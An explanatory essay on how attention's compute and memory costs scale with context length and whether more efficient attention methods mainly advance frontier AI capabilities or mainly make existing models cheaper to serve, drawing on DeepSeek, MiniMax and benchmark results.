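# Does Faster Attention for Long Contexts Accelerate Frontier AI?

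## What attention costs and how it is made cheaper

Attention is the operation in a large language model that relates each piece of a text to the pieces before it. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, an architecture built around attention, and most large language models still use some form of it. The main drawback of attention is that doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation attention requires, so many researchers look for versions that need less.

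Suppose a researcher has a paper ready to publish on a method that greatly reduces the computation attention needs for texts of a million tokens, the length of several novels. Some people think AI is already advancing faster than anyone can make it safe, so the researcher wonders whether the paper would bring more powerful AI closer or mostly make existing systems cheaper to run. *Towards Tight Bounds for Streaming Attention* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is one such paper. It proves nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the memory an algorithm needs to approximate attention. To judge what a result like that could change, we need to know how much computation and memory attention uses at each stage of a model's development and use.

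### The calculation

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. In an attention layer the model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices. This gives three new vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. The model compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones. The better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value goes into the output. Vaswani and colleagues wrote the operation for all tokens at once:

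Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each query or key. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Dividing by √d keeps these scores from growing too large when d is large. Softmax then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row, so each row becomes a set of positive weights that add up to 1. In a model that writes text, a mask sets each query's scores for later tokens to minus infinity, so their weights are zero.

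This example follows the real steps of attention with invented numbers. The three tokens are "The", "cat" and "sat", d = 4, and the query of "sat" is (2, 0, 2, 0).

| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (10, 0) |
| cat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0, 10) |
| sat | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (10, 10) |

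The output for "sat" is 0.09 × (10, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 10) + 0.24 × (10, 10), or about (3.3, 9.1). Most of it comes from "cat". A real model does this in dozens of layers, each with many parallel "heads" that have their own queries. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 61 layers with 128 query heads each.

### Quadratic work, linear memory

In the example, "sat" needs three comparisons, "cat" two and "The" one, for a total of six. A text of n tokens needs n(n+1)/2. That is about 500,000 comparisons per head and layer for a thousand tokens and about 500 billion for a million tokens, so a text a thousand times longer takes about a million times as much work. Each comparison takes about d multiplications, and adding up the weighted values takes about as many again, so the total grows as n²·d.

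The rest of the network processes each token separately, so its compute grows only in proportion to n. Attention therefore takes a modest share of the compute at short lengths but can dominate at long ones. The quadratic term hardly mattered in 2017. Vaswani and colleagues compared attention with the older recurrent layers, whose compute grows as n·d², and noted that attention needs less whenever n is smaller than d. That was true of most sentences in machine translation, where their model used vectors of 512 numbers, but in a million-token context n is far larger than d.

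Memory grows more slowly. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when a new token arrives, so the model stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them at every step. The cache holds one set of entries per token, so it grows linearly with length. It also grows with the number of layers and heads and, as Chen and colleagues point out, with the number of users, because each conversation has its own cache.

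A cache that grows linearly can still become very large. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares DeepSeek's models with a common baseline configuration that has eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each, at two bytes per number. Keys and values together occupy 4,096 bytes per token and layer. In a model of 61 layers, this comes to about 250 kilobytes per token, or 250 gigabytes for a million-token conversation. The paper puts the cache of DeepSeek's own models at about 2% of the baseline at that length. For a smaller successor, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the part of the cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, or less than a gigabyte for a million tokens.

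### Prefill and decoding

A model answers a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the KV cache. During decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the one before. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes prefill as often compute-bound, meaning that the speed of arithmetic limits how fast it runs. Decoding is memory-bound, meaning that the processor spends most of its time waiting for data.

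To produce one token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights and the entire KV cache from memory, and it does little arithmetic with each number it fetches. If eight query heads share each key, every two-byte number in the cache is used in eight multiplications and eight additions, or eight operations per byte. According to *PAT* (2025), Nvidia's B200 can perform 312 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. On these figures, its arithmetic units are busy less than 3% of the time during attention.

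The waiting limits speed. Ma and Patterson list eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory for Nvidia's Blackwell B100, which together deliver about 10 terabytes per second. Reading the 250-gigabyte cache from the example above would take 25 milliseconds at that rate, so one user could get at most 40 tokens per second, no matter how fast the chip does arithmetic. The problem has worsened as chips have developed. Ma and Patterson report that from 2012 to 2022 the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's processors (at 64-bit precision) rose 80-fold, while memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

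Operators reduce the problem by serving many users in one batch, since the chip then loads the weights once for all of them. Batching doesn't help with attention because every conversation has its own cache, so attention during decoding stays limited by bandwidth at any batch size, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Large caches also leave room for fewer conversations, and the smaller batches make loading the weights less efficient. The forum post *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention* treats this effect as one of the main reasons to want a smaller cache.

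Prefill is usually compute-bound and decoding is usually memory-bound, but there are exceptions. In the hardware simulations in *SPAD* (2025), prefill leans towards the memory limit for very short and very long prompts, and decoding leans towards the compute limit when batches are large. The general rule still explains why methods that remove arithmetic mainly speed up prefill, while methods that shrink the cache mainly help decoding.

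### When a developer pays for attention

Training and use are not single events, and long texts play a different part at each stage.

Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses the most text. The model learns to predict the next token over tens of trillions of tokens, processing whole sequences in parallel, much as in prefill. Developers have usually kept these sequences short. DeepSeek-V4 started with sequences of 4,000 tokens, where a token has on average only 2,000 earlier tokens to be compared with.

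The next stage is long-context extension, in which the developer continues training on longer sequences so that the model learns to use them. DeepSeek trained V4 on sequences of 4,000 tokens, then 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million. It used full attention at first and introduced sparse attention, which takes less compute, at 64,000. It trained DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with sparse attention from scratch, starting at 64,000 tokens, and moved to a million after 34 trillion of the 45 trillion training tokens, so about a quarter of the training ran at the longest length. This is one company's practice, and the sequence length overstates how much attention the models compute, because both pack several documents into a sequence and mask them from one another. Still, it shows that the boundary between short pretraining and long extension can move when attention needs less compute.

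In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model generates many attempts at a task, called rollouts, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model towards the better ones. Generating rollouts is decoding, so training also includes the memory-bound phase that people associate with serving customers. Rollouts can be very long when the model reasons at length before answering or works as an agent, taking many steps with tools such as a code editor. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) finds that reasoning workloads spend a larger share of their time in decoding than other workloads do. DeepSeek adapted its reinforcement learning system to sequences of a million tokens. When a higher-priority job interrupts a rollout, the system saves the rollout's KV cache and later resumes from it. Starting from scratch would waste work and bias the model towards short answers,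 because short rollouts are more likely to finish before an interruption.

The last stage is serving users, which continues for as long as anyone uses the model. Agents have made input a large part of this work, because each tool call adds text that the model has to process. *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention* cites OpenRouter data showing that the service, which passes requests on to many models, handled eight times as many prompt tokens as output tokens in November 2025. DeepSeek stores the long-lived part of its caches on solid-state drives for at least 72 hours, so that a resumed conversation can skip most of its prefill.

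A method that speeds up decoding with long caches can lower a company's costs for both training rollouts and customers' chat sessions. The method itself doesn't determine which of them gets the savings.

### The families of methods

Researchers have attacked these costs from several sides, and most new models combine more than one approach.

- Exact faster kernels, above all the FlashAttention family, compute the same output as before but work in small tiles that fit into the chip's fastest memory, which, as *PackInfer* (2026) describes, avoids traffic to main memory that would grow with the square of the length.
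- Shared or compressed keys and values shrink the KV cache, and *HySparse2* (2026) lists four ways to do it: across heads, across neighbouring tokens, across layers, or by storing each number with fewer bits.
- Sparse attention restricts each query to a selected subset of the earlier tokens.
- Linear attention, along with the related state space models, folds all earlier text into a state of fixed size, at the price that the model can no longer look up an individual past token.
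- Hybrid models use full attention in some layers and a cheaper mechanism in the others; Kimi K3, for instance, which *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) discusses, has linear attention in most of its layers and a window of a million tokens.
- Streaming and sketching methods process tokens one by one and keep a small summary, from which an algorithm can approximate the attention output within a proven error.

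Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Static Inference to Dynamic Interaction* that researchers use "streaming LLM" for several different things, including models that simply emit their answer token by token and models that listen and speak at once. Streaming attention, as Chen and colleagues use the term, concerns memory.

Attention methods that use less compute are already common in models whose design is public. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, classified 58 model releases. None of the 6 from 2022 and 2023 was a hybrid, compared with 9 of 25 from 2024 and 2025 and 17 of 27 from 2026 up to September. All eleven of the leading open-weight models they examined, whose parameters anyone can download, kept some way of retrieving individual tokens. They picked their sample by hand, and they warn against concluding that a design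 makes a model better because good models use it, since models also differ in size, data and training. Adoption is therefore evidence that developers find these methods worth having, but it doesn't measure how much the methods help.

### Frontier, capability and externality

For a worry about more powerful AI, the relevant frontier is the set of the most capable models in existence, whether or not their developers have released them. Tan and colleagues use the word more narrowly when they write of a frontier among open-weight models. DeepSeek's engineers estimate that the reasoning of DeepSeek-V4-Pro trails "state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months", by which they mean the best systems of any kind, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at the time.

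Capability, meaning the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can complete, depends on the budget. If a method cuts the cost of an answer by 90% and the user asks the same questions as before, the system is cheaper but no more capable. If the user instead spends the old budget on reasoning ten times as long, the system may solve problems it used to fail. Much of the disagreement about efficiency research is about which of these happens in practice.

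A capabilities externality is an increase in general AI capability that is a side effect of work done for another purpose. DeepSeek designs its attention to build better and cheaper models, so any gain in capability is intended. Chen and colleagues set out to close a gap between two theoretical bounds, so if a lab later used their algorithm to build a stronger model, the gain in capability would be an externality.

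Discussions of the researcher's problem often conflate three questions. One is whether the method helps at all, by saving time or memory in a real model without spoiling the output. DeepSeek's engineers can answer yes for their own design, because at a million tokens DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per generated token and 10% of the KV cache that its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, needs. A theorem about memory does not answer this question, because it doesn't establish how fast the algorithm runs on actual chips or how much error a trained model tolerates.

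The method may not help the strongest models. Their developers may already have something as good, or long contexts may not be what limits their systems. A large saving in one company's model could leave the frontier unchanged, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was months behind the frontier by its developers' estimate.

Engineering cannot settle whether such help is good or bad. The DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash report presents low cost as a benefit because it puts a capable assistant within reach of many more people. Someone who fears that AI is moving too fast could accept every measurement in the report and still regret the result if the same savings also brought the next, more powerful model sooner.

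## The case that cheaper attention advances frontier models

Developers who build more efficient attention into their models usually hope for stronger models as well as lower costs. *DeepSeek-V4* argues that ordinary attention limits how much a model can gain from longer reasoning, because the compute it needs grows with the square of the text's length, and that handling very long texts efficiently "unlocks the next frontier of test-time scaling". Epoch AI, a research organisation, made a broader case in an essay on what models could do with ten billion tokens of context.

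Together they describe four ways cheaper attention could make the best models more capable. A model could reason for longer before it answers. Developers could afford more reinforcement learning because rollouts would cost less. Agents could work on longer tasks. A model could also learn a job much as a new employee does, by keeping months of experience in its context. All four require models to use long contexts well, which they often fail to do.

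### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. The computation a model uses while answering is called test-time compute. Ordinary attention takes computation that grows with the square of the text's length, so reasoning ten times as long takes about a hundred times as much attention computation.

DeepSeek trained V4 to work at three levels of effort. Its engineers ran the reasoning tests with a context of 8,000 tokens without extended reasoning, 128,000 at High effort and 384,000 at Max. V4-Pro, the larger version, scored as follows.

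| Test | No reasoning | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2026 (competition mathematics) | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| Apex (harder competition mathematics) | 0.4 | 27.4 | 38.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 7.7 | 34.5 | 37.7 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (tasks on a command line) | 59.1 | 63.3 | 67.9 |
| MRCR (finding items in a million tokens) | 44.7 | 83.3 | 83.5 |
| CorpusQA (questions about a million tokens of documents) | 35.6 | 56.5 | 62.0 |

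Reasoning helps greatly, but on the three tests of mathematics and expert knowledge most of the gain comes within 128,000 tokens. Raising effort from High to Max adds about one point on HMMT and eleven on Apex, so the longest contexts help mainly on the hardest problems, which are also the ones that separate frontier models from the rest. Longer reasoning can also make up for smaller size. V4-Flash has less than a fifth of V4-Pro's parameters, but at Max effort it scored 33.0 on Apex, higher than V4-Pro at High.

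DeepSeek trained a separate set of specialist models for each level, using a different context limit and penalty for long answers, and then combined all the sets into one model. At Max, it also adds an instruction to reason as thoroughly as possible. The table therefore shows the combined effect of longer reasoning and training for it.

At a million tokens, V4-Pro uses 27% of the arithmetic and 10% of the KV cache that V3.2 does, even though it uses more parameters for each token (49 billion against 37 billion). V4-Flash uses 10% of the arithmetic and 7% of the cache. Some of the saving comes from storing numbers less precisely, which DeepSeek says nearly halves the cache compared with 16-bit storage.

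The effect of cheaper attention on V4's scores is harder to isolate, because DeepSeek made several other changes between V3.2 and V4-Pro. It more than doubled the total number of parameters, improved the training data, changed the connections between layers and switched to a different optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights. It also replaced the last stage of reinforcement learning with a method in which one model learns from more than ten specialist models. V4-Pro was still months behind the best systems, so it is at most evidence that cheaper attention helps a developer catch up.

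### More reinforcement learning

Long rollouts make reinforcement learning slow and expensive. *Sparrow* (Zhou, Sadhukhan et al., 2026) cites an estimate that generating rollouts accounts for more than 70% of the cost of each training step for reasoning models. Cheaper attention would let a developer run longer rollouts, or more of them, for the same money.

Epoch AI explains why the number of attempts matters as well as their length. A model rarely succeeds at a very hard task, and it learns little from a batch of attempts that all fail. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, a batch of 50 has a 39% chance of at least one success, while a batch of 200 has an 87% chance. Epoch's example of such a task is choosing a direction for AI research, where months can pass before anyone knows whether the choice was good. Long contexts also help produce the training signal, because a model grading a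 long piece of work has to read it and reason about it. Generating text with less compute also helps with making training data. The developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2, for example, had language models generate tools, tasks and transcripts for its training.

MiniMax, another Chinese company, tried this at scale. The model in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) uses linear attention in seven of every eight layers and ordinary attention in the eighth. MiniMax calculated that M1 needs less than half as much arithmetic as DeepSeek R1, an earlier reasoning model, to generate 64,000 tokens, and about a quarter as much to generate 100,000. These figures are theoretical, and the two models differ in size and design as well as in attention.

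The full reinforcement learning run took three weeks on 512 of Nvidia's H800 processors. MiniMax puts the rental cost at $534,700, or roughly $2 for each of about 258,000 processor-hours. That sum excludes the cost of the base model and of the 7.5 trillion tokens of further training that preceded the run. During the run, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 68% to 80%, and the average answer grew to more than 20,000 tokens.

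MiniMax first trained M1 with a limit of 40,000 tokens per answer, then raised the limit in steps to 80,000, and released models with both limits. The 80,000-token model did better than the 40,000-token model on 13 of the 17 tests MiniMax reported, tied on one and did worse on three. Most of the gains were small. Scores rose from 83.3 to 86.0 on AIME 2024, from 62.3 to 65.0 on the programming test LiveCodeBench, and from 55.6 to 56.0 on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs. The largest gain was on logic puzzles, from 80.1 to 86.8.

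The run is good evidence that a fairly small budget can pay for reinforcement learning with long answers. It is weaker evidence about attention, for several reasons:

- MiniMax also introduced a new training algorithm, CISPO. In a separate experiment on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, CISPO matched a rival algorithm with half as many training steps, so it may account for much of the low cost.
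- The 80,000-token model is a continuation of the 40,000-token one. It had more training, on harder problems and with a modified objective, and might have improved without the higher limit.
- MiniMax had no twin of M1 with ordinary attention throughout, which could have shown what the same run would otherwise have cost.

The new attention design also caused a problem in training. The software that generated rollouts and the software that trained on them computed different probabilities for the same tokens, and the model stopped improving until the engineers raised the numerical precision of its output layer. They had not seen this problem in smaller models with ordinary attention.

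MiniMax's M1 also did not lead the field. OpenAI's o3 already allowed 100,000 tokens of output and scored 91.6 on AIME 2024. An updated DeepSeek R1 scored 91.4. MiniMax noted that nearly all competitive reasoning models still used traditional attention at the time. More efficient attention brought MiniMax closer to the leaders, and it may later have done the same for DeepSeek.

### Controlled tests of cheaper rollouts

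Zhou and colleagues isolated the effect of attention on rollouts in much smaller models. They trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 on difficult mathematics, with rollouts of up to 37,000 tokens. Some runs generated rollouts with full attention and others with sparse attention. The model being trained used full attention in both cases, so any difference came from the rollouts.

With the right settings, sparse attention generated rollouts 2.2, 2.4 and 2.0 times as fast for models with 1.7 billion, 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, respectively. Models trained on these rollouts were as good as those trained on full-attention rollouts. If generation takes 70% of a training step and becomes 2.2 times as fast, the step takes 0.3 + 0.7/2.2, or about 62%, of its original time, so a developer could run about 60% more steps in the same time.

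Training collapsed when the authors made attention too sparse, because the model learns from text that a slightly different model wrote. To measure the difference between the sparse and full versions, the authors took the smaller of the two probabilities they give each possible next token and added these up. This overlap is 1 when the versions are identical. If one version gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the other gives each 0.5, the overlap is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

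The average overlap was a poor predictor of whether training would stay stable. With the smallest model, training was stable when each token could consult 4,096 earlier ones and collapsed when it could consult 2,560, though the average overlap was nearly the same (0.977 and 0.968). The approximation was almost perfect for most tokens in both cases, but a small number of badly mismatched ones caused the collapse. Training was stable when the overlap of the worst 5% of tokens stayed above a threshold of between 0.86 and 0.90. The authors kept it there by letting the model consult more tokens as the text grew.

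Other experiments support this. *Sparse-RL* (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on rollouts generated with a compressed KV cache, filtering out abnormal rollouts and reweighting the rest. The models kept more than 96% of the performance they reached with a full cache. In *Training Large Reasoning Models Efficiently via Progressive Thought Encoding* (2026), the cruder method of keeping only the most recent tokens in the cache clearly lowered performance.

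These results support the claim that more efficient attention reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning, but frontier models are far larger than the models tested. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the best achievable speedup falls as models grow, because attention makes up a smaller share of the computation and larger models tolerate less sparsity. In their experiments, they also aimed to match the results of ordinary training with less compute. A developer would get a stronger model only by using the saved compute for more training.

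### Longer tasks for agents

An agent's context fills quickly with tool results and its own reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 saved space by deleting its earlier reasoning whenever the user sent a new message, so it had to work out again how far it had got. With a window of a million tokens, V4 keeps all of its reasoning for as long as it is working with tools. In the coding tests, DeepSeek allowed V4 up to 500 steps and 512,000 tokens.

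AI models have quickly become better at long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. *Context rot* (Lee, 2025) notes that models have improved steadily on this measure, and that if the trend continued they would handle tasks of several days within a few years. By January 2026 METR was working to extend its tests to harder tasks, because its updated collection had relatively few that could challenge the newest models (METR, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

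Long tasks in ordinary office work are still hard for AI models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two models at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

It is unclear how much of the progress on long tasks depends on long contexts, since an agent can also discard context. For BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, DeepSeek cleared the accumulated context and let its model continue with a fresh one. The model, V4-Pro, scored 83.4 this way, close to the 85.9 of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. An agent that can start afresh, or keep notes in a file, can finish a task much longer than its context window. More efficient attention would still help such an agent by letting it keep more detail before it has to start again.

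### Months of experience in context

Epoch AI's most ambitious argument is about continual learning, the ability to keep learning after release. A person who starts a job learns many things that nobody wrote down, such as which mistakes to avoid. A language model's weights usually stay fixed after release, so what it learns in one conversation is lost in the next. But models can also learn from examples in their context. Epoch argues that if the context were long enough to hold months of work, a model could gain experience without any change to its weights.

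Epoch calculates how long the context would have to be if the model recorded its work as screenshots. It assumes 250 tokens per screenshot and two screenshots per second, or 500 tokens per second.

| Context | Seconds of recording | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 2,000 | about half an hour |
| 10 million tokens | 20,000 | about six hours |
| 10 billion tokens | 20 million | about eight months |

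Ten billion tokens would cover eight months of recording day and night, or nearly three years of recording only someone's eight-hour workdays.

Text takes far less room. Epoch supposes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, 125 words per minute, which adds 45,000 words, or about 60,000 tokens. The daily total, rounded up to 100,000 tokens, comes to about 36 million a year. A window of 40 million tokens could hold a year of experience, if text is enough to capture it.

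These lengths are why the argument depends on attention research. With ordinary attention, processing 40 million tokens takes 1,600 times as many comparisons as processing one million. The KV cache would take up 10 terabytes in the common baseline configuration, which uses 250 gigabytes per million tokens. DeepSeek puts V4's cache at 2% of the baseline size, which would be about 200 gigabytes and fit in the memory of a few processors. DeepSeek has the same goal, and lists online learning, in which a model keeps learning while in use, among the future directions that efficient long contexts make possible.

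One objection is that the skills people gain on the job are hard to put into words, so a written record would lose much of what matters. Epoch partly agrees, and suggests that a model could use its idle time to reorganise what it has recorded, or that developers could store experience as a trained KV cache, which can hold more than a written summary. It also points out that someone has to digitise the experience and give the model access to it, whatever attention method the model uses.

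Epoch names two further bottlenecks. The first is slow experiments. If a model works on a task for weeks, researchers wait weeks to learn whether a new training method helped. Epoch quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who considers this perhaps the strongest reason to expect slow progress. More efficient attention removes part of the delay. Using the earlier figures for Nvidia's B100, a model writing a million tokens would spend about three and a half hours reading the baseline cache, and a cache 2% the size would cut this to about four minutes. Loading the weights and waiting for any laboratory tests or software builds would take as long as before.

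The second bottleneck is cost. According to Epoch, Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token context but did not release it because it was too expensive to run. This is a rare public case of a leading developer withholding a capability because of the cost of long contexts.

Epoch expected these bottlenecks to be resolved soon because context lengths had been growing 30-fold per year, but that growth has since slowed. Lee dates the first million-token windows to early 2024, and DeepSeek-V4, from 2026, has a window of the same size. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in July 2025 that nothing prevented a context of 100 million words. Lee agrees that Anthropic could build one but thinks it might be extremely expensive to use.

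### How well models use long contexts

A million-token window is of little use if the model fails to use most of what is in it. Mai and Attia (2025) warn in *HELM Long Context* that a model that accepts long inputs may not handle them well. They note that earlier models failed even to find a single sentence in a long document.

Leading models have since become much better at that simple test, but small changes make it hard again. Lee describes a study from February 2025 by researchers at Adobe, who hid sentences such as "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" in a long text and asked which character had been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden, because the question and the sentence have no key word in common. When the text grew to 32,000 tokens, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 99% to 70% and that of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from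 88% to 30%. Accuracy fell more on questions that needed two steps of reasoning. Lee concludes that work lasting days or weeks will be harder still, because it is both longer and more complicated.

Those models are now old, but later measurements show a milder form of the same pattern. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents. The median model lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Most of the models also invented more answers about things not in the documents. For GLM 4.5 Air, the rate of invention rose from 3% to 12%.

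*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test of long contexts, tested 26 models at eight lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. It gave each model one overall score for lengths up to 128,000 tokens and another for lengths up to a million. The second score was 24.3% lower on average. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by only 8.5%, while the score of a version of GLM-4.7 without reasoning fell by 60.5%. Part of the average drop occurred because the test cut out the middle of any text that was too long for a model's window, so models with shorter windows never saw some of the answers.

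The losses depended heavily on the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for retrieving specific items fell from 84.96 to 49.67 when the range extended to a million tokens. It still scored 98.32 on in-context learning, in which the model sees many labelled examples and then labels a new one. Code understanding also held up fairly well in many models. Absolute scores also vary with the method. DeepSeek used a version of the same retrieval test with different scoring and gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 76.3 at a million tokens.

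The in-context learning result is encouraging for Epoch's argument about continual learning, because a model can pick up a pattern from a very long record even when it can't reliably find a particular item in it. But sorting new cases by labelled examples is much simpler than learning a job. An employee also has to remember details such as what a particular customer asked for in March, which is closer to the retrieval that got worse.

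Agents have shown a related weakness in Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a small vending machine business. Epoch reports that models sometimes "derail" and lose large sums well before their context windows are full. Chatbot users see something similar when a model keeps repeating an old mistake and they have to open a new chat.

Training on longer texts doesn't automatically help. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), models generally did best when trained on sequences of intermediate length, though longer training sequences tended to work better for tests with longer texts. If faster attention lets a developer pretrain on much longer sequences, the model may gain nothing on short tasks and could even do slightly worse.

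### Whether training improves the use of context

Epoch AI replies that the weakness is temporary. It says that reinforcement learning has already improved how models use their contexts, and that training on whole long tasks rewards a model for staying coherent to the end. It cites OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long reports, as a product trained this way. If Epoch is right, more efficient attention would reduce the compute needed both for long contexts and for the training that makes them useful.

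V4-Pro's scores offer some support. Its score on retrieval from a million tokens rose from 44.7 without reasoning to 83.3 at High effort. Even so, DeepSeek reports that the model's retrieval is stable up to 128,000 tokens and visibly declines beyond that. Huang and colleagues found a similar difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models. Of 15 reasoning models, 11 lost less than 25% of their score when the range extended to a million tokens, while non-reasoning models lost between 19.8% and 60.5%. They treat this as a correlation, because reasoning models also differ in their training data and in how much they write before answering.

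MiniMax-M1 is a counterexample. When MiniMax extended the model's training from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens per answer, its retrieval scores fell slightly, from 76.1 to 73.4 at 128,000 tokens of context and from 58.6 to 56.2 at a million. The extra training favoured difficult mathematics and programming, so the model got more practice writing long answers than reading long inputs. Reinforcement learning probably improves a model's use of context when the training tasks require it, but such tasks are expensive to build and slow to run.

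Lee doubts that training will be enough and suspects that the problem is attention itself, which makes a model consider every earlier token each time it writes a new one. Lee thinks models may need a different way of organising what they have read. If Lee is right, some research on attention would be more important for the frontier, because a mechanism that helped a model to focus would make it more capable as well as cheaper to run. This would matter less for work like Chen and colleagues' on streaming attention. Their algorithm aims to reproduce the output of ordinary attention with less memory, so a model that used it would keep whatever weaknesses ordinary attention has.

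## The case that the savings mostly serve models already in use

A method that reproduces the output of ordinary attention with less memory can at best leave a model as good as it was. This is the main reason to expect such research to lower costs more than it advances the frontier. Many of these methods are applied to a finished model without changing its weights. Besides streaming methods, they include eviction, which deletes keys and values the model seems unlikely to need, and quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits.

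*DeepSeek-V4*, by contrast, uses an attention design that an operator can't add to an older model by updating the serving software. Its attention layers merge every 4 or every 128 tokens into one cache entry, and the model learned to work with those entries during training.

On this view, the savings go to whoever runs the model. An operator who compresses the cache can fit more or longer conversations on a machine and pays less for each. The developer of the next model benefits only if the method also helps with training.

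### Why training gains less

Compressing the KV cache does nothing for pretraining, because the model generates no text at that stage. Methods that reduce the arithmetic of attention could help, but most pretraining sequences are short. In a comment under *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention*, the post's author suggests, without much confidence, that the quadratic term matters little at those lengths and that the later training on longer texts takes far less compute than pretraining. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is an exception because it was trained on much longer sequences, but it relied on sparse attention built into the model.

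Users send models far more text than they get back, as the OpenRouter data showed. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, however, a question of a few lines can lead to an answer of tens of thousands of tokens. A method that reduces the computation and memory used for prompts therefore helps an operator more than it helps someone training a model on mathematics.

Researchers working on streaming methods usually give serving as their reason. In *SubGen*, Zandieh, Han and colleagues (2024) found that cached keys tend to cluster, so their algorithm keeps a few random samples from each cluster instead of every key. They wrote that growing memory use limits practical applications such as chat systems. Chen and colleagues call managing the cache one of the key challenges in deploying large models. Stated motives are weak evidence, though, because authors pick an application that readers will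 recognise, and an algorithm written for chat systems can run just as well in a training cluster.

### Other ways to handle long texts

More efficient attention matters less to the frontier if developers can get the same abilities in other ways. One is retrieval, in which software searches a large collection of documents and puts only the relevant passages into the prompt. Another is to have an agent summarise its old context and continue from the summary, or start afresh, as DeepSeek's model did in web research.

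Developers can also buy more memory. *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention* points out that a machine with more memory can hold larger caches and serve larger batches without any change to the model. AMD's *4-bit KV Caching in LMCache* describes a cheaper version, in which the operator moves compressed caches from the processor's fast memory to larger, slower storage.

A leading lab can often pay for a long context when an important task needs one, so a more efficient method may only save it money. But the substitutes for a long context have limits, because a search finds only what the model's queries target and a summary can leave out a detail that matters later. Memory is also not always affordable, as Google found with its unreleased 10-million-token version of Gemini.

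### TurboQuant, from paper to serving software

*TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025), a quantization method from Google, is a good example of how this research reaches users. It compresses each vector by rotating it at random and then rounding its entries. The rotation spreads any unusually large entry over all the others, and it leaves the dot products that attention depends on unchanged if the queries are rotated in the same way. The rotated entries follow nearly the same bell curve, so one short list of rounded values suits them all, and the method needs no tuning on sample data.

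Rounding makes the dot products slightly wrong in a consistent direction. The second step removes this bias by using one more bit per number for the leftover error. The total error is provably close to the smallest that any method could achieve.

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the same average score on LongBench, a collection of tasks with long texts, whether the method stored each number in the cache in 3.5 bits or the model used the usual 16. Both scores were 50.06, and the 3.5-bit cache was about 4.6 times smaller. With 2.5 bits, the score fell to 49.44.

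In March 2026 Google promoted the method to a wider audience. Zandieh and Mirrokni (2026), in *TurboQuant*, wrote that it could compress the cache to 3 bits without retraining or loss of accuracy. They named compressing the cache in models like Gemini as a major application, but did not say that Gemini uses the method.

Most such methods never get much further. The Weekly Kaitchup's *TurboQuant* (2026), a newsletter article, reports that researchers had already published well over 100 better ways to compress the cache, yet most serving programs offered only simple ones. But vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, added TurboQuant on 15 April, according to the documentation of *turboquant plus vllm*, a related software package. That was three weeks after Google's announcement and about a year after the paper.

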